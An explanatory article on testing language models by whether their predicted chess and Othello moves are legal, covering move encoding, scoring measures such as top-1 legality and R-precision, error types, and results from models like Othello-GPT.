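# Testing Language Models on Legal Moves: Board-Game Rules as Ground Truth

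## The method and the two games it mostly uses

A language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. It is hard to check whether it continues text correctly, because nobody can list every correct continuation of an ordinary sentence. Thousands of words could follow "she opened the door and", and people would disagree about many others. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* that people often have to prepare fill-in-the-blank tests for language models, and that scoring usually accepts only one exact answer.

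The rules of chess or Othello determine which moves a player may make in any position, and a short program can list them all. A legality test uses such a program to check whether the moves a language model predicts are legal. Researchers either train a model on written records of games or ask an existing model to play.

### Next-token prediction and the test loop

Language models read and write tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are words and fragments of words in English text, and moves or parts of moves in a game record. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the network so that, at each point in a game record, the move that actually came next becomes more probable. It does this by lowering the sum of −log p(move | earlier moves) over all the moves in all the games, which includes no term for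 the rules, the board or the winner.

The ideal predictions depend on how the training games were played. If a program picked uniformly at random among the R legal moves in each position, a model minimizes its loss by giving each legal move a probability of 1/R and everything else zero. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a model trained on such random-play games as learning this uniform distribution. Expert games, which people or engines played to win, shift a model's predictions towards good moves, so a legal blunder may get almost no probability.

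A researcher takes a transcript, which records a game only as a sequence of moves, and cuts it off at some point. The model receives the moves up to the cut and returns its most probable next move. A rule engine (a program that carries out moves on a virtual board) replays the same moves from the start of the game to get the board state. The board state is what stands on each square, plus anything else the rules need, such as whose turn it is. From it, the engine derives the legal set, meaning all the moves the rules allow in that position, and the researcher checks whether the model's move is in that set. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran this check at every step of every game in a set kept out of training. At each step the model received the real game up to that point, so an illegal prediction did not affect later positions.

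Toshniwal and colleagues used python-chess, a free programming library, to process their chess data. At the start of a game, its list of legal moves includes the knight moves Nh3, Nf3 and Nc3, and it rejects a8a1, which would move a black rook on White's turn. A predicted move can differ from the one the player made and still be legal. If it is illegal, a program can identify which rule it broke.

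### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game begins with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a move consists of "outflanking" opposing discs by placing a disc so that an unbroken row of them lies between it and another disc of the player's own colour. The row may run in any of the eight directions and may be a single disc long. All outflanked discs, in every direction, must then be flipped to the player's colour, even if the player would rather leave some unflipped. Flipped discs do not cause further flips.

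Players must move if they can. A player who cannot outflank anything loses the turn, and the opponent moves again. The game ends when neither side has a move, which can happen before the board is full. Since four of the 64 squares start occupied, no game lasts longer than 60 moves.

The federation's sample game shows how little of this a transcript records. Black may open at C4, D3, E6 or F5. (Li and colleagues label the board differently, so in their paper the same four openings are C5, D6, E3 and F4.) Black plays C4, trapping the white disc on D4 between C4 and the black disc on E4, and D4 turns black. White can answer at C3, E3 or C5 and plays C3, which traps D4 on the diagonal between C3 and E5 and turns it white again. The transcript is now C4, C3. The disc on D4 has changed colour twice, but D4 is not in the transcript and never will be, because players cannot place a disc on a central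 square.

Working out which squares are occupied is easy, because a disc stays where a player puts it and a square is full once it appears in the list of moves. Working out the colour of each disc is harder. Li and colleagues observe that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves so far, but its full contents (black, white or empty) generally are not, because each disc's colour depends on a chain of later flips, which depend in turn on the colours of the surrounding discs.

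Passes make the task slightly harder. The usual transcript leaves them out, so after a pass the same player moves twice in a row with nothing to mark it, and determining whose turn it is requires working out that the other player had no legal move. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the model Li and colleagues released as Othello-GPT predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions overall and in 98.67% of those just after a pass.

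### Chess

Chess has six kinds of piece and a longer rulebook. The international chess federation, FIDE (2022), defines a legal move as one that meets every relevant requirement in its articles on piece movement, castling and check. The way each piece moves is simple on an empty board but more complicated when other pieces are in the way. Only the knight can jump over other pieces, so the legality of a long move by a bishop, rook or queen depends on every square along the line.

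A player may not make any move that puts or leaves their own king in check, meaning under attack by an enemy piece. A piece that shields its king from an enemy rook, bishop or queen is pinned and cannot leave the line of attack, even if its path is clear. To judge whether a bishop move is legal, a program may therefore have to locate the king, an enemy piece on the far side of the board and everything between them.

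Two further rules depend on earlier moves. In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook jumps to the square the king has just crossed. A player permanently loses the right to castle once the king has moved, and loses the right to castle with a particular rook once that rook has moved. If the king steps forward and back again, the pieces stand exactly as before, but the player can no longer castle. Castling is also temporarily illegal if the king is in check, if it would cross or land on an attacked square, or if any piece stands between the king and the rook. In an en passant capture, a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, and the enemy pawn may capture it as though it had advanced only one square, but only on the next move.

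A photograph of the board would therefore not be enough to determine the set of legal moves. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) train networks to output the complete state after every move, which they describe with 75 entries, 64 of them for the squares. The other eleven cover the side to move, the castling rights, any en passant capture available, and two move counters, one of which matters for draws. Even this leaves out the record of earlier positions that a referee would need to rule on draws by repetition.

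### How moves become tokens

Othello needs almost no encoding. Li and colleagues give each playable square one token, for a vocabulary of 60, and write a game as a string of at most 60 tokens. A4 is token 4, for example, and H6 is token 58. The numbers give the network no information about the board's geometry. It starts from random weights, so anything it learns about which squares are neighbours must come from the games.

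For chess, Toshniwal and colleagues used the move format of the Universal Chess Interface (UCI), a protocol through which chess programs communicate with the software that displays the game. A move is written as its start square followed by its end square. The protocol text, *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, gives the examples e2e4 for an ordinary move, e1g1 for White castling on the king's side, and e7e8q for a pawn that reaches the last rank and becomes a queen. Toshniwal and colleagues split each move into its squares, so that "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3" becomes the six tokens e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3. Their vocabulary has 77 tokens: the 64 squares, six piece letters, four letters for promotion and three special symbols. Walker and Lyons instead used one token per move, with a token for every combination of start square, end square and promotion, 20,480 in all. Most of these are illegal in any given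 position, and many are illegal in every position.

UCI notation does not record which piece moved or whether it captured anything. White's kingside castling is written e1g1, which leaves out the rook's move from h1 to f1. A sample game in the FIDE rules contains an en passant capture that UCI would write as e5d6, which leaves out d5, the square of the captured pawn. This information can still be recovered, because the moves and the fixed rules together determine a unique board at each step. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes this point about Othello, and it applies equally to chess.

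Splitting a move into two tokens also allows a sharper question. Take the game e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, with White to play, and add the single token f1. The model's next token is now its choice of end square for the piece on f1, a bishop, which can legally go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. An answer of g1 points to a mistake about what stands on f1, since bishops do not move sideways. An answer of g2 points to a mistake about the neighbouring square, where White has a pawn. Toshniwal and colleagues sort illegal answers into four kinds along these lines:

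| Kind of illegal answer | What is wrong with the end square |
|---|---|
| Unreachable | No piece of any type could get there from the start square |
| Syntax | The piece on the start square does not move that way |
| Path obstruction | Another piece is in the way |
| Pseudo legal | The mover's own king would be in check afterwards |

Standard algebraic notation, which players use on their scoresheets, does not allow this kind of question. It gives a letter for the piece and the square it moves to, so the bishop's move to b5 is Bb5. In the same position, the prompt "B" could refer to the bishop on f1 or the one on c1, so the researcher cannot ask about just one of them. The notation also reveals the type of piece that moves, which is part of the answer. How a move is written also depends on the position. When two knights can reach f3, the player has to add a file or rank, as in Ngf3, to show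 which one moves.

Piece letters are useful when the researcher controls them. Toshniwal and colleagues inserted them before a random fraction of moves in some training runs. At test time, they could then end a transcript with N, for knight, and check whether the model's next token was a square from which the player whose turn it was could move a knight. In the position above, f3 and b1 are both correct.

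### From chess to Othello

In 2020, several people trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on chess records to see how well the networks could play. Toshniwal and colleagues used the same approach to test state tracking, meaning whether a model keeps up with a situation that changes as the text goes on. Chess suited this test because the true state is always available and a program can check the model's answers. They found that a model trained on enough games predicted legal moves with high accuracy, but left open what form any representation of the board inside the network might take.

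Li and colleagues took up that question a year later and switched to Othello. Its rules and board state are much simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise. They also wanted to build in as little knowledge as possible, unlike the designers of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, who supplied the board structure and the rules. Researchers still use both games. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) studies a network of the same design as Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million random-play games, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses chess, again because the true rules are explicitly known.

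### From legal moves to a world model

All this work relies on the fact that the legal moves depend on the state of the board, which the transcript does not show. In Othello, as *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) notes, the current board determines the legal moves completely. So if a model reliably produces legal moves for games absent from its training data, it must compute something from the moves that serves the same purpose as the board. A natural candidate is a representation of the board itself, which the model updates after each move and uses to predict the next. A network that works this way has a world model, meaning an internal representation of the state behind a sequence and of how that state changes, which the network uses for its predictions. The rival explanation is that the model uses what Li and colleagues call "surface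 statistics", a long list of correlations among moves that yields legal continuations without any representation of the board. Such shortcuts can account for some legal play. For instance, no square appears twice in an Othello transcript, so a model can avoid every occupied square without tracking the colour of any disc. Different boards can also have the same legal moves, so a correct prediction requires only the squares that affect the next move. Reliable legal play is therefore evidence that a model may represent the board, but this evidence is weaker the more shortcuts a test leaves open.

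## Scoring a prediction against the legal moves

Researchers compare a model's probabilities with the legal moves in several ways, and a model can score well by one measure and be mediocre by another. Toshniwal and colleagues trained a chess model on 200,000 games, then gave it the start square of the next move played. Its first choice of end square was legal 97.7% of the time. When they took as many of its top choices as there were legal end squares, an average of 85.6% of those choices were legal.

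In the formulas below, h is a transcript, L(h) is the set of legal moves after h, R is the number of moves in L(h), and p(a | h) is the probability the model gives to move a. If a chess model writes each move as two tokens, a can also be the next token alone, and L(h) the set of legal choices for that token.

### Soundness and completeness

A sound model never chooses an illegal move after a valid transcript. If m(h) is the chosen move, soundness requires m(h) ∈ L(h) for every valid transcript h that leaves at least one legal move. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* defines soundness relative to a decoding policy, the rule that turns the model's probabilities into one chosen move. The simplest policy, greedy decoding, takes the most probable move. The same network can therefore be sound under greedy decoding but unsound when a program samples moves according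 to their probabilities.

A complete model treats every legal move as possible, and a sound model predicts only legal moves. A model can easily have one property without the other. A program that always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order is sound but incomplete. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all tokens is complete but unsound, so a program that samples from it will often play illegal moves.

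Getting both soundness and completeness from game records alone is harder. Legal games contain no examples of forbidden moves, so a learner cannot tell whether a move that never appears is illegal or merely rare. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* cites a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold, which shows that no learner can be sure of recovering the true language from samples, even within the simple class of regular languages. The theorem rules out a guarantee for a whole family of languages, so a network could still learn one particular game exactly. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that soundness alone is achievable in theory.

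### The measures

Top-1 legality is the share of test positions in which the model's most probable move is legal:

top-1 legality = (number of positions where the most probable move is in L(h)) ÷ (number of positions)

The top-1 error, or illegal-move rate, is one minus the top-1 accuracy. It estimates how far a model falls short of soundness under greedy decoding, on positions like those in the test. It counts only the top-ranked move, so a model can have zero error by identifying just one legal move per position.

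R-precision looks further down the ranking. If T(h) is the set of the model's R most probable moves, then

R-precision = |T(h) ∩ L(h)| ÷ R

A score of 1 means that every legal move ranks above every illegal one, so it covers both soundness and completeness. But the rule engine supplies R, the number of legal moves, so the model does not have to show how many moves are legal. A model trained on expert games may also rank a legal blunder below an illegal move. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute their score of 85.6% to the emphasis on meaningful moves in such games.

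Li and colleagues also count errors in the model's top N moves, where N is the number of legal moves. An illegal move in the top N is a false positive, and a legal move outside it is a false negative. Both sets hold N moves, so each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one. The two counts are therefore equal, and their sum is 2N(1 − R-precision). Unlike R-precision, this sum gives more weight to positions with many legal moves. Li and colleagues used it to check whether a change inside the network altered the predictions correctly, because top-1 legality was already almost perfect and the expected changes affected only about two squares of the legal set.

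Neither ranking score uses the sizes of the probabilities. Legal probability mass does:

legal probability mass = sum of p(a | h) over all a in L(h)

The total probability a model assigns to legal moves is the chance that a move sampled from the model is legal, so it measures soundness under sampling. It doesn't measure completeness, because a model that puts all its probability on one legal move scores a perfect 1 even when other moves are legal.

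To test completeness, a researcher has to decide what "possible" means, since a network of this type gives every token at least a tiny probability. The usual answer is a threshold ε. The moves the model allows are then

A(h) = all moves a with p(a | h) > ε

and the researcher compares A(h) with L(h). Extra moves count against soundness and missing ones against completeness. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, set ε at 0.01. They prove that a model which allows exactly the legal moves after every valid transcript also allows exactly the legal games. The result holds only for a perfect match.

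The choice of ε can hide how much total probability a model gives to illegal moves. Suppose an Othello position has ten legal moves, and a model gives each of them a probability of 5.5% and each of the other 50 squares 0.9%. The model has perfect top-1 legality and R-precision, and at ε = 0.01 its set of allowed moves exactly matches the legal moves. But 45% of the moves sampled from it will be illegal.

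The last measure is the share of games without an illegal move. It is strict, since a single illegal move fails the whole game, and it depends on how long the games are. The model can either predict each move of a recorded game or continue from its own moves, in which case its earlier choices determine the positions it faces later.

### A worked example

In this example, the chess game from the previous section, e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, is followed by the single token f1. The model has to predict an end square for White's bishop, and the legal ones are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6, so R = 5. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

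| End square | Invented probability | Legal? |
|---|---|---|
| b5 | 0.46 | Yes |
| c4 | 0.27 | Yes |
| e2 | 0.12 | Yes |
| g2 | 0.06 | No, White's own pawn is there |
| d3 | 0.05 | Yes |
| g1 | 0.02 | No, bishops do not move sideways |
| a6 | 0.008 | Yes |
| Six other squares | 0.002 each | No |

The most probable square is b5, so the model passes on top-1 legality. Its five most probable squares are b5, c4, e2, g2 and d3. Four of them are legal, which gives an R-precision of 0.8. There is one false positive (g2) and one false negative (a6), for a total of two errors. The legal probability mass is 0.46 + 0.27 + 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.008 = 0.908, so about one sampled move in eleven would be illegal.

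With ε = 0.01, the model allows six squares. Two of them, g2 and g1, are illegal, and the legal square a6 is missing. Raising ε to 0.1 leaves only b5, c4 and e2, which are all legal, but d3 and a6 are missing. Lowering it to 0.005 includes all five legal squares and both illegal ones. No threshold gives exactly the legal set, because g2, which is illegal, ranks above d3, which is legal.

### From moves to games

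A small error rate per move can become a large one per game. If each move is illegal with probability e, independently of the others, a game of T moves has no illegal moves with probability (1 − e)^T. Li and colleagues report a top-1 error of 0.01% for their Othello model trained on random-play games and 5.17% for the one trained on expert games. Over 60 moves, about 99.4% of games would have no illegal moves at the first rate, and about 4% at the second. *How High Is 0.6?* found an error of 0.06% for the random-play model, which would lower its share from 99.4% to 96.5%.

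A model's errors cluster in certain kinds of position, so they are not independent. Toshniwal and colleagues found that, when the prompt named a piece other than the king, the chess model trained on 200,000 games left the king in check in 7 of the 26 answers where the player was already in check, and in none of the 835 where the player was not. Errors within a game can also share a cause. For example, a model that has the wrong colour for one Othello disc may misjudge several later moves.

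If errors cluster in certain games, the formula underestimates the share of games without errors. At an error rate of 5.17% per move, a 60-move game contains 3.1 errors on average. If all the errors fell in a third of the games, those games would average about nine errors each and the other two thirds would have none. Clustering by stage of the game has a slight effect in the opposite direction. If errors could occur only at the same ten moves in every game, slightly fewer games would be free of errors than the formula predicts.

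The formula also assumes that the games pass through the same kinds of position as the test. When Vafa and colleagues had Li and colleagues' expert-trained model produce complete games, 100% were valid, where the formula predicts 4%. The 5.17% error rate came from positions that human players had reached, and the model's top-ranked moves seem to lead to positions where it makes fewer errors. When each of the model's moves had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal move, 66% of games were valid. At that rate, about 55% of 60-move games have no replacements, so only around a quarter of the games with replacements can have stayed legal to the end. With a 10% chance of replacement, 5% of games were valid.

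Perfect scores need similar caution. In a separate test, the prompt gave the letter for a type of piece, and one of Toshniwal and colleagues' models named a legal start square in all 1,000 positions. If the true error rate were e, the chance of no errors in 1,000 independent positions would be (1 − e)^1000. This falls below 5% once e exceeds about 0.3%, so the result rules out higher error rates with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.3% would still produce an error in about one 60-move game in six. Ruling out rates above 0.01% would take about 30,000 positions without an error, and more if many of them came from the same games. A sample of any size cannot prove soundness, because soundness covers every valid transcript.

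### What a score has to beat

An untrained network, which has the same design as the trained one but random weights, is a natural baseline. Li and colleagues found that the most probable move of an untrained Othello-GPT was illegal in 93.29% of positions. Picking one of the 60 playable squares at random gives a legal move with probability R/60, where R is the number of legal moves. On the first move, four squares are legal, so a random guess succeeds 6.7% of the time, about as often as the untrained network did across positions.

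Beating these baselines takes very little knowledge. In the bishop example, a random guess among all 64 squares is legal 7.8% of the time. A guesser that knows which 25 squares at least one type of piece could reach from f1 on an empty board succeeds 20% of the time. One that also knows the piece is a bishop has seven squares to choose from and succeeds 71% of the time, without knowing where any other piece stands.

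Researchers can also compare the model with a guesser that uses only the move number, choosing from a table of the moves most often legal at that point in a game. In Othello, it can open with C4 every time and never be wrong. If it can also cross off the squares already in the transcript, it has few left to choose from near the end. A high average over whole games may include many positions that the table could handle, and researchers can check for this by comparing the model with the table at each move number. In some games, a guesser needs even less information. In Vafa and colleagues' cumulative Connect-4, one that ignores the board can score above 99%.

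Toshniwal and colleagues also report a "random legal" baseline of 19.6%, the chance that a random choice among the legal end squares matches the one the player chose. This suggests about five legal choices per prompt. Guessing this way would score 100% on legality.

### Sampling and the choice of positions

When a program samples moves instead of taking the most probable one, it usually applies a temperature T, which changes each probability to

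p_T(a | h) = p(a | h)^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p(b | h)^(1/T) over all moves b)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. Lower values favour the most probable moves, and higher ones make unlikely moves more likely. With the invented bishop probabilities, the chance of an illegal move is zero under greedy decoding, 1.3% at a temperature of 0.5, 9.2% at 1 and 26% at 2. Another common policy, top-k sampling, draws only from the k most probable moves. With k = 4, the program would choose among b5, c4, e2 and g2, and 6.6% of its moves would be illegal. Readers therefore need to know the decoding policy to interpret an illegal-move rate.

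*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* directly compares greedy decoding with top-k sampling. A chess model trained on 10 million random-play games played out games from 1,000 ten-move openings. It chose the moves for both sides, while a program kept White's moves legal. Black's side failed at some point in 17.2% of the games under greedy decoding and in 31.5% under top-k sampling with k = 4.

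The test positions matter as much. The 97.7% at the start of this section comes from prompts that named the piece the player moved. When Toshniwal and colleagues named a different piece that also had a legal move, top-1 legality fell to 91.9%. Many of these prompts required moves that no good player would consider, and about a third named the king, compared with 13% of the original prompts. Both sets leave out pawns and use only positions after 51 to 100 moves, so neither figure represents legality over a typical game.

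Unfamiliar openings have a larger effect. One model in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* was trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Against an opponent that played random legal moves, it failed in 10.7% of games that began with ten moves from its training data, 24.4% of games that began with 20 random moves, and 49.5% of games that began with 60. The random openings were also longer, so part of the increase may come from starting later in the game.

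### Why a model makes an illegal move

A model can make an illegal move because it gets the format, the board position or a rule wrong, or because of unlucky sampling. A legality score does not distinguish between these causes.

Output format matters little for Li and colleagues' Othello model, because every token in its vocabulary names a playable square. The chess vocabulary also has promotion letters and an end-of-game marker, which a model can produce at the wrong time. In the results above, the model trained on random play failed in 17.2% of games, but illegal moves accounted for only 6.0 percentage points of that. In the rest, the model produced the end-of-game marker too early. With chat models, which answer in ordinary text, the researcher must also decide how to extract a move from the reply and whether to allow a second try.

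A researcher can easily detect unlucky sampling by looking up the model's most probable move in the same position. If that move is legal, greedy decoding would have avoided the error, but the probability the model gave to the illegal move still needs an explanation.

Telling whether a model has the board wrong or the rule wrong is harder. If a model answers g2 in the bishop example, it may have lost track of the pawn there, or it may never have learned that a piece cannot land on one of its own side. One way to find out is to give the model more information about the board and see which errors go away. Toshniwal and colleagues did this by inserting piece letters before some moves in training. With only 15,000 training games, the model trained without piece letters made 168 syntax errors (answers that did not fit how the piece moves) in 1,000 prompts, while the model trained with them made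 20. Most of those errors therefore seem to have come from not knowing which piece stood on the start square. Path obstruction errors did not improve, going from 48 to 58.

The amount of training data had a similarly uneven effect. Without piece letters, increasing the training set from 15,000 games to 200,000 cut syntax errors from 168 to 1, path obstructions from 48 to 10, and moves that left the king in check from 40 to 12. A model needs information about only one square to avoid a syntax error. The other two kinds of error depend on several pieces, so they could occur because the model tracked the board incorrectly or because it had only partly learned a rule.

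A second approach uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activations. If an illegal move would have been legal on the probe's board, an error in the network's internal board is a plausible cause. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* applied this check to its chess models in games where the opponent chose moves to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. For the model trained on 10 million random-play games, only 14.4% of the illegal moves were legal on the probe's board. This counts against board errors as the main cause, but it does not show that the model had the rules wrong. The network may represent the board correctly, in a form the probe can read, and still not use it to choose a move.

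### Violation classes in Othello

*From States to Dynamics* sorts illegal Othello moves into three classes: moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that outflank no discs, and out-of-turn moves, which would have been legal for the other player. Out-of-turn moves also outflank no discs for the player whose turn it is, so they are strictly a special case of the second class, but the paper counts them separately.

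All three can occur on the second move of a game. After Black opens with C4, White may play C3, E3 or C5. C4 is already occupied. B4 is empty and next to a black disc, but playing there outflanks nothing. F5 is illegal for White but would have been legal for Black.

A model needs only the list of earlier moves to avoid the first class. Avoiding the second also requires knowing the colours of the discs, and avoiding the third requires knowing whose turn it is.

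To measure how often Othello-GPT breaks these rules, the authors sampled 1,000 games from it at temperature 1. At each step they added up the probability that the model gave to illegal moves, which is one minus the legal probability mass. They report that the probability of an illegal move rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. This figure is cumulative. If q(t) is the illegal probability at step t, the curve shows

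1 − (1 − q(1)) × (1 − q(2)) × … × (1 − q(t))

averaged over the games that are still legal at that point. So 7.1% is roughly the chance of at least one illegal move in the game so far, and the chance at any single move is much smaller. Spread evenly over 58 moves, it comes to about 0.13% per move.

That is still about thirteen times the 0.01% top-1 error that Li and colleagues reported. Part of the gap may come from the positions, since they tested on games that the model had not produced. But the two measures would differ even on the same positions, because top-1 error counts a position only when the model ranks an illegal move first, whereas the curve also includes the small probabilities on illegal moves further down the ranking. Over 58 moves, a top-1 error of 0.01% would give an illegal move in only about 0.6% of games.

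Of the 1,000 sampled games, 115 (11.5%) contained an illegal move, which is more than the curve suggests. The average behind the curve drops each game after its first illegal move, which tends to remove the games where the risk was highest. It also leaves out positions just after a pass, where the model errs more often.

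## Models trained from scratch, tested on unseen games

A network that starts from random weights and trains only on game records can learn about the rules only from those records. If it predicts legal moves in games outside its training set, it cannot simply be repeating stored games. Most of the evidence on legality comes from these experiments. Their results depend heavily on how many games the network trained on, who played them, and which positions the researcher tested.

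### Chess with 15,000 to 200,000 games

Toshniwal and colleagues used the design of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but trained their own network from scratch on chess alone. The network has 12 layers (successive stages of computation) and about 85 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It can take in 512 tokens at once, enough for the longest game in the data. Training on the largest set took less than a day on one graphics card.

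The games came from Millionbase, a free collection of nearly 2.9 million high-quality games. The researchers removed duplicates and kept games of 10 to 150 moves, counting each player's turn as one move, which left about 2.5 million. They drew 200,000 of these at random for training and made smaller training sets of 15,000 and 50,000 games from them. For the test positions, they took 1,000 transcripts from a separate set of 50,000 games and cut each one off after 51 to 100 moves. None of these shortened transcripts appears in the training data.

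Each prompt ends with a start square, and the model has to supply the end square. In the first version of the test, the start square holds the piece the player actually moved next. In the second, it holds a different piece, picked at random from those with a legal move. Neither version uses pawns, because their moves are too limited.

| Training games | Legal, piece actually moved | Legal, another piece | R-precision, piece actually moved | R-precision, another piece |
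|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 57.7% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 80.6% | 78.5% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 85.6% | 83.8% |

When the prompt named the piece actually moved, training on about thirteen times as many games cut the share of illegal answers elevenfold, from 26.0% to 2.3%. For other pieces the share fell about fourfold, from 34.5% to 8.1%. Training on expert games keeps R-precision low in both versions, and R-precision hardly depends on which piece the prompt names. Naming an unexpected piece mainly affects the model's first choice. When a strong player has decided to move a piece, one or two end squares usually stand out as sensible, and recognising them is often enough to give a legal answer, but this doesn't help with a piece that nobody would want to move.

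The kinds of error support this explanation. With 200,000 training games, naming another piece raised the number of moves that left the mover's own king in check from 12 to 49, which accounts for more than half of the increase in errors. Path obstructions rose from 10 to 26, and syntax errors rose only from 1 to 4.

Part of that increase is because the second version names the king more often, but its king moves are also harder. When the king was not in check and the prompt named it, the model moved it onto an attacked square in 4 of 101 cases in the first version and 31 of 296 in the second. At the first rate, 296 prompts would have produced about 12 such errors. Another failed prompt named the queen on c8 while Black was in check. The queen's only legal move was to c7, into the attacker's line of attack, but the model answered c6. Players would seldom choose such a move, so the training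 games contain few examples like it.

Rooks show the same pattern. The model moved them through or onto another piece in 3 of 355 prompts when the player had moved the rook, and in 17 of 267 when the player had not. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the network may have imitated the safe, unobstructed moves in its training games without learning a general procedure for checking lines and attacks. Such a procedure should work equally well whether or not the player moved the rook. But the error counts could also come from a network that learned the procedure imperfectly and applies it less reliably to unusual moves.

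### Hints about the pieces

In some training runs, the researchers inserted piece letters, which act as occasional hints about the board. Models trained on the two smaller datasets did best with letters before 25% of the moves, and those trained on the largest did best with 15%.

With 15,000 training games, the hints raised legality from 74.0% to 88.4% for the piece actually moved, and with 50,000 they raised it from 92.9% to 94.9%. With 200,000, it fell slightly, from 97.7% to 97.0%, although legality for other pieces rose from 91.9% to 93.1%. Hints help most when training games are scarce, because with enough games the moves alone provide nearly all the information the hints would add.

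The model trained with hints on 15,000 games gave a legal start square in 91.3% of positions when the prompt named only the type of piece actually moved. The model trained with hints on 200,000 games made no errors on that test, and it was right in 99.6% of positions when the prompt named another type. But when it was given the start square of another piece, 6.9% of its end squares were illegal. Since it could nearly always locate the piece it had to move, most of these errors must have come from mistakes about the other pieces or the rules.

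A further variant supports this. The researchers put a letter before every move, in both the training and test transcripts, to tell the model what kind of piece was moving. With 200,000 training games, the model gave legal answers 98.2% of the time for the piece actually moved and 95.2% of the time for other pieces, so nearly one in twenty answers to these harder prompts was still illegal.

### Access to the earlier moves

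The position on a chess board contains almost everything about the past that matters for the next move, but the network receives the moves and not the board. A rook may have stood on the same square since the twelfth move, and a model that can no longer access that move has no direct way to determine where the rook is. Transformers address this with attention, which lets each layer draw information directly from any earlier token. Attention requires a lot of computation for long texts, so engineers often restrict or approximate it.

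Toshniwal and colleagues restricted a model's attention to the 50 most recent tokens, which cover 25 moves. The legality score for the piece actually moved fell from 74.0% to 69.5% with 15,000 training games and from 92.9% to 86.0% with 50,000. For 200,000 games, the paper lists the same five scores for this model and the Performer, another design, which looks like a copying error.

The loss was probably so small, even though every test transcript is more than 50 moves long, because the window applies to each layer separately. A token can pick up information from 49 tokens back, and the layer below may already have brought that information from another 49 tokens further back. Over 12 layers, information from the opening can in principle reach the end of the game, although it has to be preserved through several steps.

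The researchers also trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read. Their legality was 60.2%, 73.8% and 93.4% for the three training sets. The transformer led by 19 points with 50,000 games and by about 4 with 200,000, so direct access to earlier tokens helps, but a network can reach fairly high legality without it. The comparison is not entirely even, because the LSTMs had 24 to 32 million parameters and the transformer had 85 million.

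The Reformer and the Performer, two designs that approximate attention with less computation, reached 88.0% and 95.8% after training on 200,000 games. The researchers found the Reformer particularly hard to train on the largest set, so its low score may be due more to the training than to the design. A larger standard transformer with 24 layers did worse than the 12-layer one on 15,000 games (67.8% against 74.0%) and slightly better on 200,000 (98.2% against 97.7%). A low score can therefore come from a network that is too large for its data as well as from too few games.

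### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained separate copies of a smaller, eight-layer transformer on two kinds of Othello games. For the random-play version, a program generated 20 million games for training and 3.8 million for testing. For the expert version, the researchers collected 7,605 games from one online archive and 132,921 from another, and used 80% of them, about 112,000, for training.

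The Othello models' top-1 error rates were 0.01% for random play and 5.17% for expert games. These rates are not directly comparable with the chess percentages because the Othello test covers every move of each game and leaves the choice of move entirely to the model.

By a rough estimate, most test games matched the start of some training game until around the tenth or eleventh move and were new from then on, with about 50 moves still to play. Black has four opening moves and White has three replies to each, so the first two moves can be played in 12 ways. If each of the next eight turns offered about six legal moves, there would be about 20 million ways to play the first ten moves, which is also the number of training games. A network that had stored every training game would therefore have no matching game to copy for most of each test game. A stricter test removed one of the four opening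 moves from the training data, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Why expert games might teach the rules less well

In random-play games, a move that never appears is probably illegal. Suppose a position has ten legal moves and occurs 50 times in the training data. The program plays each legal move with probability 1/10, so the chance that a given one never appears is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If experts reach the same position 50 times and play a poor but legal move once in a thousand, the chance that it never appears is 0.999^50, or about 95%, so its absence is almost no evidence that it is illegal.

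Few whole positions occur 50 times, but the same reasoning applies to patterns that recur across positions, such as a row of discs that a player can outflank. A model trained on random games also incurs a large loss if it gives a legal move almost no probability, because that move will be played next in about a tenth of such positions. A model trained on expert games incurs very little loss when it gives a legal blunder almost no probability. It mainly learns which moves players don't make, and only some of those are illegal.

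This explains why a model trained on expert play may rank legal blunders no higher than illegal moves. But the moves experts prefer are all legal, so it does not yet explain why the model's most probable move would be illegal.

Another difference appears when the model is unsure of the board. In an invented example, suppose the model gives a corner square a 60% chance of being legal, and experts take an available corner 80% of the time because opponents can never flip a disc there. The best prediction for the corner is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. A second move is certainly legal, but experts choose it at most 20% of the time when the corner is available and half the time when it is not, so its probability is at most 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 32%. The best prediction therefore ranks the corner first, although the corner will be illegal 40% of the time.

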